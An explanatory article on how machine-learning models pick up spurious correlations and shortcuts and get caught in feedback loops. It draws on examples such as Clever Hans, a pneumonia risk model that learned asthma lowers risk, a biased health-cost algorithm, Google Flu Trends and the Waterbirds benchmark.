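# Spurious Correlations and Feedback Loops in Machine Learning

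## How a learned pattern can differ from the process behind the data

In machine learning, a computer finds a rule in recorded examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting rule, called a model, takes a description of a case, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns a prediction. A model can predict the outcomes in those examples very well even if its rule has little to do with what produces them. This happens in two main ways. The examples may contain a spurious correlation, an association that does not reflect how the outcome comes about and so can fail when conditions change. Or the model may be part of a feedback loop, in which its output changes the data that people later use to run, test or retrain it.

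In both cases, a learned pattern differs from the data-generating process, which is the real sequence of causes, measurements and recording steps that produces the data. For a file of loan records, that process includes the borrowers' incomes, the bad luck that made some of them default, the form they filled in, the officer who turned some applicants away and the clerk who typed in the result. The computer receives only the file that this process produces.

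### Fitting a function to a record

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, discuss the much-cited example of a classifier meant to tell cows from camels in photographs. The developer wants a function that maps any picture of a cow to the word "cow", whatever the weather, breed or scenery. Nobody can write that function down, so the developer collects labelled photographs and lets an algorithm search for a function that reproduces the labels. For any fixed set of photographs, infinitely many functions do so perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one the search returns. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand, so a function that responds to the colour of the ground can label most of the photographs correctly.

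The ordinary search procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write xᵢ for the i-th photograph, yᵢ for its label, θ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's prediction, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty for predictions that miss the label. ERM looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

which is the average penalty over the n training examples. "Risk" is the statistician's word for expected loss, and the risk here is "empirical" because the average runs over the examples in hand, not over all the cows and camels the model will ever meet.

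Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write the same average in a form that makes its weakness easier to see. They sort the examples into groups, each a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, such as "cow on sand". If p(g) is the share of group g in the data and L(g) is the average loss within that group, ERM minimises

Σ p(g) · L(g), summed over all groups.

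A rare group has little effect on the average penalty. The penalty compares only the prediction with the label and doesn't include the attribute (here, the ground). Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs show the animal on its usual ground. A rule that uses only the ground scores 95% but gets all of the other 50 wrong. This is a reason to look at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, as well as the average.

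Testing a model on held-out data can miss this problem. Developers set aside a random part of the data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. The random choice is meant to give both parts the same distribution. This test is good at exposing overfitting, where a model has merely memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. But a random split also keeps the proportion of cows on grass the same in both parts, so the rule about the ground would score about 95% on the held-out photographs too. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a new case entering the record usually goes at random to either the training data or the evaluation data. Mistakes in measuring or recording the outcome therefore appear in both.

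Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer neural network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on similar test images, so the network's very good results on such images could not show which one it had learned. When location no longer matched category, the network dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule. The researchers add that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have learned the location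 rule, so the rule learned depended on the network's design as well as the data.

### A horse with the right answers

Psychologists encountered the same problem more than a century ago. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans that seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in only two of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst eventually found that Hans was responding to movements the questioners made unintentionally.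 They bent slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads very slightly upward when the count reached the right number, which stopped it.

Hans answered correctly, but not by the method his owner claimed. More exhibitions would not have revealed this, because a questioner who knows the answer supplies the cue every time. They were equivalent to testing a model on held-out data from the same dataset. The difference showed only when a test completely broke the link between the cue and the answer. In an earlier series of 108 tests, von Osten had supplied blinders that were much too small, and in 39 tests nobody could say whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly did not see the questioner. Counting the doubtful tests as "not seen", as von Osten did, would suggest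 that Hans got about half his answers right without any visual help.

### Names for the gap

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which exist in data, from shortcuts, which appear when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. However strongly cows and grass are correlated in the photographs, a model that identifies cows by their horns and humps has not taken a shortcut. Horns and humps are core features, which are input features that belong to the process the developer wants the model to capture. Reliance on a shortcut is also called "Clever Hans behaviour".

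Behind many spurious correlations stands a confounder, a third factor that influences both a feature and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Bell and Wang give the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate, though nobody could dim the night by damming the bay. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the stored memories of AI agents, puts the idea in terms of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Two quantities can rise and fall together in the data with no arrow between them, and the association is then spurious. (Some authors also use "confounder" loosely, for the shortcut itself.)

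The problem can lie in the label as well as the features. Developers often can't record the outcome they care about, so they train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as arrests for crime. Pagan and colleagues treat measured features and outcomes in general as imperfect proxies; a credit score, for instance, stands in for a person's ability to repay. A model could predict arrests perfectly in a test set, even though the training and test data would both count crimes that led to no arrest as no crime.

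A shortcut usually goes unnoticed until there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model that learned to recognize cows by the grass around them can fail on a photo of a cow on a beach.

### What counts as spurious

The term "spurious" has no settled definition. Statisticians usually define it causally. A correlation is genuine if changing one variable changes the other, and spurious if the association comes from chance or a third factor. This definition is clear but hard to apply in machine learning, because the training data are a fixed record of the world and the learning algorithm cannot change a variable to test its effect. It also classes some good predictors as spurious. Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night, since the moon affects both.

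Fever does not cause infection, and lowering it does not cure the infection, but a doctor can still use a patient's temperature for diagnosis. Fever is part of the process the diagnosis should track, and infection will produce it in other hospitals too. The name of the ward may also predict infection, but it reflects how one hospital assigns beds, so it is useful only as long as that hospital keeps sending infected patients there.

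Many machine-learning researchers instead use a statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it does not hold across settings. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, explain the term by saying that such correlations tend to change when real-world data shift. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this idea to check for spurious correlations. It divides each contextual variable into ranges, computes the average of the series within each range separately for the training, validation and test portions, and treats large differences between portions as a sign of a potentially spurious correlation. This is far easier than establishing causes, but the result depends on which settings are compared. Comparing photographs from two different pastures, for example, would not reveal that the correlation between cows and grass is spurious.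 A causal relation can also fail the check, as when drought ruins harvests less in places where farmers irrigate.

Researchers still disagree about how to define a spurious correlation. In a 2024 survey, Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label, and require that the same attribute appear with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes perfect correlations. If every photograph of a waterbird carried the photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird did, the signature would predict the label perfectly but would still be the wrong feature to use. They instead call a correlation spurious when the feature is not relevant to the task as intended. This definition covers the signature, but whoever sets the task then determines which features are spurious. If the task were to identify the bird's habitat instead of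 its anatomy, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious.

Bell and Wang looked at what researchers do in practice. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, found 713, drew 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 that the field cites often. In these 65 works they found authors judging a correlation mostly by what it does, and they grouped the judgements under four headings:

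- relevance: the correlation has to do with the task;
- generalisability: it holds on unseen data;
- human-likeness: a person doing the same task would use it;
- harmfulness: relying on it hurts nobody.

These criteria are all less firm than they sound. No function generalises to every possible distribution, so requiring generalisation means little unless researchers specify the target distribution, which Bell and Wang report they rarely do. Human-likeness is an odd requirement for a system meant to outperform doctors. The criteria can also conflict. Amazon's automated screening tool marked down women's résumés because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. That pattern might well hold for the company's next batch of hires, in which case it would meet the generalisation criterion and still be plainly harmful.

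The evidence is two people's reading of published papers, so it shows how researchers justify their choices in print, which may differ from how they make them. The main finding is still hard to dispute. Bell and Wang also conclude that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder, which seems to go a little too far. The beholder picks the task and the range of conditions, but once someone has stated both, researchers can use data to test whether an association holds under those conditions.

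*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve a model's performance on new data from the same distribution. Stopping the model from relying on the correlation may therefore lower its score on an ordinary test set.

### Open and closed loops

Data often changes while people fit models to it, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Engineers distinguish open-loop systems, whose output has no effect on their input, from closed-loop systems, whose output feeds back into their input. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six to eight whatever the temperature. A heater on a thermostat is closed-loop because its heat changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. If the thermostat hangs directly above the heater, it will register a comfortable 20 degrees and cut the heat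 all winter while the far end of the room stays cold. Its readings are accurate, but only for the air above the heater.

Pagan and colleagues apply the distinction to automated decisions. A loop closes when a decision feeds back into an earlier part of the system that produced it, and they sort loops into five types according to which part the decision changes. For example, a loop closes when a model's decisions determine which cases enter the record, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the people whose loans it approved. Retraining on new data does not close a loop by itself. If the same cases would have entered the record whatever the model decided, the system is still open-loop, but with memory. They find that loops can reduce a bias as well as preserve or strengthen it.

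A model that relies on a shortcut and a model in a bad feedback loop are both accurate on their own data but wrong about the process behind it, so both pass the test that developers ordinarily run. More data helps correct a shortcut if it comes from a different source. In a feedback loop, the model's own decisions can prevent that data from being collected. Suppose a factory closure causes a run of defaults in one postcode, and a lender's model learns to refuse applicants who live there. Later the factory reopens. Because the lender makes no loans in that postcode, it records no new repayments there, and the next model, trained on the same records, learns the old pattern again.

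## How spurious correlations get into data

Some correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data, and others come from the way people collect it. Steinmann and colleagues call the first kind world-induced. An example is the correlation between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds spend more time there. They call the second kind sampling-induced, because it exists only in the dataset. Either kind can mislead a model, but for a developer who suspects a spurious correlation, the more practical question is usually whether more data of the same kind would remove it.

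Collecting more data usually does not remove a spurious correlation. The correlation in a sample differs from the correlation in the underlying distribution only by chance error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n independent examples. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the error about ten times smaller. Spurious correlations have five common sources: confounding, selection, records that reflect what staff did, proxy labels and leakage, and coincidence. Of these, only coincidence is pure chance error and fades as the dataset grows.

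### Confounding

In a causal diagram, a confounder has one arrow to the feature and another to the outcome, with no arrow between those two.

In a hypothetical dataset, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans. The first is a specialist centre where 30% of patients have the disease, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. At the second, only 5% of patients have the disease, and the scanner prints no mark. The hospital is the confounder because it determines both whether a scan has the mark and how likely the patient is to be ill. The mark therefore predicts illness in the pooled data, where 30% of marked scans come from ill patients, compared with 5% of unmarked ones.

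Every scan at the first hospital has the mark and no scan at the second does, so the mark cannot help a doctor at either hospital tell an ill patient from a healthy one. If the second hospital later buys the same scanner, a model that relies on the mark will estimate its patients' risk at 30%, six times the true rate. A million more scans from each hospital would only make the estimates of 30% and 5% more precise.

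Different data would help. Suppose the first hospital had printed the mark on 90% of its scans and the second on 10%, regardless of the patient's health. The pooled figures would still look impressive, with illness in 27.5% of marked scans and 7.5% of unmarked ones. But at the first hospital the illness rate would be 30% with or without the mark, and at the second 5% with or without it. Averaging the two hospitals' rates, weighted by their equal shares of patients, gives

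0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

for marked and unmarked scans alike. Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder. It works only if somebody recorded which hospital each scan came from, and if each hospital supplied scans of both sorts. In the original case the first hospital has no unmarked scans, so there is nothing to compare. The problem is not just hypothetical, as audits of chest X-ray models have found.

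Sometimes a confounder is what the developer wants the model to use. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a bird's build and abilities affect both where it lives and whether people class it as a waterbird, so these traits are the confounder that links the background to the label.

### Selection

Selection can create a correlation between two unrelated traits. In the causal diagram, an arrow runs from each trait to inclusion in the dataset.

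Suppose a school gives a scholarship to any child who is either an exceptional musician or an exceptional sprinter. One child in ten is a musician, one in ten is a sprinter, and the two talents are independent. Out of 10,000 children, the numbers are:

| | Sprinter | Not a sprinter |
|---|---|---|
| Musician | 100 | 900 |
| Not a musician | 900 | 8,100 (no scholarship) |

Among all 10,000 children, 10% of musicians are sprinters, and so are 10% of non-musicians. The school's records cover only the 1,900 scholarship holders. Among them, 10% of the musicians are sprinters, but so are 100% of the non-musicians, because children with neither talent didn't get scholarships. A model trained on these records could learn to predict that every non-musician is a sprinter and that no musician is. That rule is right for 1,800 of the 1,900 scholarship holders (95%), but for only the same 1,800 of all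 10,000 children (18%).

A dataset of ten million scholarship holders would show the same pattern, and so would a test set drawn from it. To check whether the pattern came from how it selected students, the school would need records of the children it turned away.

Medical researchers select in a similar way when they keep only patients whose records are complete enough to study. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by physical condition, with class 1 for healthy people and higher classes for sicker ones. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. Researchers who require plenty of data on each patient therefore tend to select sicker people.

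That result establishes the bias in who gets in, but not a particular false correlation. One could arise if people who live near the hospital also visit more often, because some of them will have long records without being very ill. Among the patients who pass the filter, living nearby would then be correlated with better health, even if it had no effect on health.

Someone can also plant a correlation on purpose. Steinmann and colleagues describe a backdoor attack in which an attacker adds images with a small coloured patch to the training data and gives them all one label, such as "horse". The trained model works normally on ordinary pictures but labels any picture with the patch "horse". More data does not help either if the attacker supplies the same share of it.

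### Records that reflect what staff did

Hospital records describe what the staff did as well as how ill the patients were. The best-known example of the trouble this causes is a mid-1990s pneumonia project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Its researchers wanted to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. On one dataset, a method that learned readable if-then rules produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death.

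Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The hospitals knew this and usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. That care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in talk slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The causal diagram has two paths from asthma to death. The direct path raises the risk, the path through intensive care lowers it, and the death figures reflect both combined. For illustration, suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, 6% would die with it, and 11% of other patients die. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the recorded death rates would be 6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others. Asthma would be correctly associated with lower risk in those records, but a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home on that basis would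 expose them to a 20% risk of death.

The hospital needed the probability that an asthmatic patient would die if sent home, but the model estimated the probability of death under the usual care. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the distinction in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability if somebody sets X to x. Fokoué stresses that observational data, however much of it there is, cannot in general give the second probability without assumptions about causes. Deliberately withholding intensive care would produce the missing data but would be unethical.

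The pneumonia researchers' most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features, scored 0.77. (The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it. They could also have fixed the asthma problem in a neural network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

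Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Their new model adds up a separate risk score for each of 46 features and for ten pairs of features, so a person can plot and inspect each contribution. It scored 0.857 on held-out patients, better than any other method they tried, but it too gave asthma a negative risk score. The mistake did not lower the model's test score because the held-out patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients.

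The plots also showed, unexpectedly, that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care, but did not confirm it. In the heart rate plot, about 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for anyone whose heart rate was normal.

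Staff decisions about what to measure can be informative too. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of that type. Their models also accounted for age, sex and race. In the main comparison, result or timing improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing did better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

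Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. The survival rate was 85.4% for the first group, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. In the causal diagram, severe illness has one arrow to death and another to the doctor's decision to order a test at 4 a.m. This has the same structure as the example of the hospital and its scanner mark, except that the confounder here is severe illness, which a doctor would like to know about.

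Discarding the timing as noise would therefore be a mistake, as Agniel and colleagues argue. The hour of a test reflects a doctor's judgement that may not appear anywhere else in the file. But this signal depends on local routine. If a hospital started drawing everybody's blood at 4 a.m., the hour would lose most of its meaning, and a model trained on the old records would rate healthy patients as high-risk. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, and they warn that part of the timing effect may come from real daily rhythms in the body, which are hard to separate from doctors' decisions about when to test. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a daily pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to staff testing the sicker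 patients more often.

Another year of records from the same hospitals would make estimates of these patterns more precise but wouldn't remove them. To correct for them, researchers need to know why staff treated or tested each patient, or have data from places with different practices.

### Proxy labels and leakage

The label, the column that the model is supposed to predict, can also be flawed. A proxy label is affected by the thing of interest and by at least one other factor, so the model learns to predict everything that affects the label, not only the thing of interest.

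Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Algorithms of this type affect millions of people. This one used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Sick people generally cost more to treat, but cost also depends on access to care, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

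The researchers compared the scores with the actual health of nearly 50,000 primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the help programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

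The algorithm did not take race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. It would have passed an audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs. More billing data would only have improved its predictions of bills. But changing the label made a large difference. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores if the label was total cost, and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even that label is imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

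Leakage means training a model on information that will not be available when someone uses the model. Usually, the leaked feature is a consequence of the outcome. For example, a model meant to detect infections when patients arrive at hospital might be trained on data with a column for antibiotics. Doctors prescribed most of those antibiotics after diagnosing an infection, so the column largely reveals which patients were infected. The held-out data contains the same column, so the model scores very well in testing, but the column is empty when a new patient arrives.

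Real leaks are often less obvious than this. A leak can occur in the rows of a dataset instead of its columns, as when a random split puts one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the test set. The model can then do well on the test by recognising the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that leakage had affected at least 294 publications across 17 fields.

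Adding more data does not fix the leak if the new rows have the same antibiotics column or the new patients are split in the same careless way. To fix it, the developer mostly has to find out when staff filled in each column, remove anything they entered after the time of prediction, and keep all of each person's records on the same side of the split.

### Coincidence

If a developer tries enough features, some will correlate with the outcome by chance. Neither the feature nor the outcome causes the other, and no third factor connects them. Ye and colleagues attribute these correlations to sampling noise, the random variation in any sample from a larger population.

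Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 1,000 features, and the value of each feature for each patient is a coin flip. Each feature has about a 2.1% chance of agreeing with the diagnosis for at least 15 of the 20 patients, so the researcher can expect about 21 features to look at least 75% accurate. With 200 patients, the chance that a feature matches at least 75% of the diagnoses is less than one in a trillion, so the researcher can expect to find none.

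There is a useful rule of thumb for this. Among m unrelated features and n independent examples, the largest correlation that chance is likely to produce is about

√(2 ln m / n)

when n is much larger than ln m. With 1,000 examples, this comes to 0.12 for a thousand features and 0.17 for a million. Searching through more features makes the problem worse, but slowly, while a hundred times as many examples makes it ten times smaller. An ordinary held-out test also catches coincidences, because a lucky feature has no reason to be lucky again. This fails if the researcher chose the features by looking at the whole dataset, test portion included, which is another form of leakage.

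Google Flu Trends is the usual cautionary example of coincidental correlation, though coincidence was only part of its trouble. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that figure a week or two late, and Google hoped to estimate it sooner from searches. The developers compared 50 million common search terms with 1,152 data points, covering 128 weeks in nine regions, and kept 45 terms.

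Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the search for terms to use in Google Flu Trends was very likely to find some that matched past flu figures but had no connection to flu. The developers had noticed some of these and removed them by hand, including searches about high-school basketball. The basketball season falls in winter, when flu also peaks, so the correlation came from a confounder, the time of year, rather than pure coincidence. More ordinary winters would only have confirmed it. The seasonal link broke in 2009, when the H1N1 pandemic began in spring, and Google Flu Trends missed the outbreak.

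Google revised the system that year, but its estimates later became too high instead of too low. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Simple projections from the CDC's delayed figures were more accurate.

Lazer and colleagues think changes to the search engine were the most likely cause. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses for searches about symptoms such as cough or fever. Both changes could increase searches about flu even when flu itself had not increased. Google never published the 45 terms, so outsiders could not test this explanation directly. If this explanation is right, more weeks of data would have helped little, because the search engine had changed what people searched for in those weeks.

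## Why training favours the shortcut

A spurious correlation in the data does no harm until a model relies on it. When a photograph shows a gull in front of a forest, a network could learn to recognise the gull, which is clearly visible. Researchers have several explanations, which do not fully agree, for why ordinary training so often produces a model that relies on the forest instead.

### The Waterbirds dataset

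Much of this research uses one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. In the training set they put 95% of each kind on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) gives the group counts:

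| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly. It would get the other 240 wrong, scoring 0% on both landbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

The average loss that ERM minimises, Σ p(g) · L(g), counts each group's loss in proportion to the group's share of the data. The worst-group loss ignores the shares:

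L_worst = max L(g), the largest average loss of any group.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1. A model that classifies by the bird itself and gets 6% of the images in every group wrong has a loss of 0.06 on both measures, so ERM would favour the background rule. But large networks can fit every training image, and a model that classified every bird correctly would have a loss of 0 on both measures, so the average loss alone can't explain the shortcut.

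Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights that earlier training on other images had produced. After one pass through the Waterbirds training set it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, which is close to what the background rule would score. After 300 passes it classified every training image correctly. Its test scores were then 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. (The test set has each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so the researchers weighted the groups by their training shares to get the average. In a plain average, the background rule would score 50%.)

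Waterbirds is an imprecise benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group changed, in one case by about 34.7%. The paper also uses a version of the dataset with corrected labels. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody has listed. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that keeping the loss low on known groups does not directly control the loss on an unlisted group.

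### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules even when the data would support more complex ones. Researchers had long cited it as a reason neural networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed its drawbacks, using data for which they could define "simple" exactly. They measured how simple a feature is by counting the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If one class lies on the left part of a line and the other on the right, one cut separates them, but if the classes alternate in five stretches along the line, it takes four.

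In one dataset, each example had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One coordinate needed only a single cut to separate the classes, while each of the other 49 needed four. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers broke their link with the label by shuffling their values among the examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all 49 others made no difference. Networks trained on composite pictures, which had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, likewise used only the digit.

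Shah and colleagues then made the simple coordinate less predictive by placing 10% of the examples in a narrow band where it gave no information about the label. The best possible accuracy from that coordinate fell to 95%, while the complex ones still allowed 100%. The networks used the simple coordinate anyway, so simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on new data from the same distribution.

These datasets are invented, and Shah and colleagues offer the wider lesson as a conjecture. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier studies relied on partly synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. It is still hard to say how many cuts it takes to tell a forest from an ocean in a photograph, or whether recognising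 a gull takes more.

More direct evidence on real images comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they regularly recorded its output scores for the bird and the background of each image separately. The background scores settled much sooner than the bird scores. They measured this only on landbirds over land, the largest group.

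Balancing the groups may not remove the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can hurt some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### How fitted examples stop contributing

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns first, but doesn't explain why training fails to add the other feature later. Part of the reason is gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each reducing the loss a little.

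Code the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be the model's score for image x. The margin m = y · f(x) is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the weight of an example in the next step is

1 / (1 + e^m).

The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so an image that the model already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing, whichever feature made it confident.

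Suppose a model is trained on 100 bird images, 95 of them with the matching background, and starts with every margin at 0, so that each image has a weight of 0.5. The 95 matching images push the model towards using the background and the other five push it away, which leaves a net push of 0.5 × (95 − 5) = 45. All 100 images push it towards using the bird, with a total push of 50. If the background is much easier to extract from the pixels, the model will still learn it first and will behave for a while as if it used only the background. A model that used only the background would stop changing when its margins reached ln 19, or about 2.94, on the matching images and −2.94 on the exceptions. Each matching image would then have a weight of 0.05 and each exception a weight of 0.95, so the pushes towards and away from the background would cancel (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75). The push towards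 the bird would have dropped from 50 to 9.5, and half of it would come from the five exceptions.

The name for this effect, gradient starvation, comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with points on a plane. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, a small network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) did not make the network use the other coordinate.

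Theory from 2026 makes the conditions more precise. Fazla and Hashemi prove, for a simplified model of training in which the network behaves almost linearly, that the shortcut leads early on if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut. For Waterbirds α is 0.95, so 2α − 1 is 0.9, the same ratio as 45 to 50 in the example above. The background must therefore be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird to take the lead. A high correlation is not sufficient by itself. But Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, which makes the condition difficult to check on photographs before training.

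*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer, trained on small random batches, without the near-linear simplification. The label depends on whether two input coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone, but a third coordinate usually equals the label. The paper proves that the network learns the third coordinate first and exponentially fast, because once the weights into and out of a hidden unit have matching signs, growth in one speeds up growth in the other. The margins then become large on the majority of examples, where the shortcut works, so the gradients shrink and the real rule stays suppressed. As the number of input coordinates grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent.

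The full proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, at 5% for example, the network eventually learns the real rule too. It also keeps the shortcut, and separate parts of the network represent the two. This corrects the impression from the 2020 experiment that a network never learns a starved feature.

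*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that larger training steps reduce reliance on the shortcut. In a network trained on coloured digits, a unit's use of colour would build up, then drop after a single large update. The paper tentatively attributes these updates to misclassified exceptions to the colour pattern, but has not isolated them as the cause.

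### Memorising the exceptions

The ResNet-50 that trained for 300 passes fitted every exception in the training set but still did badly on new ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such a network uses the shortcut for most images and memorises the rest. A model with far more parameters than it needs can fit an exception using details found only in that image, without changing its predictions for any others.

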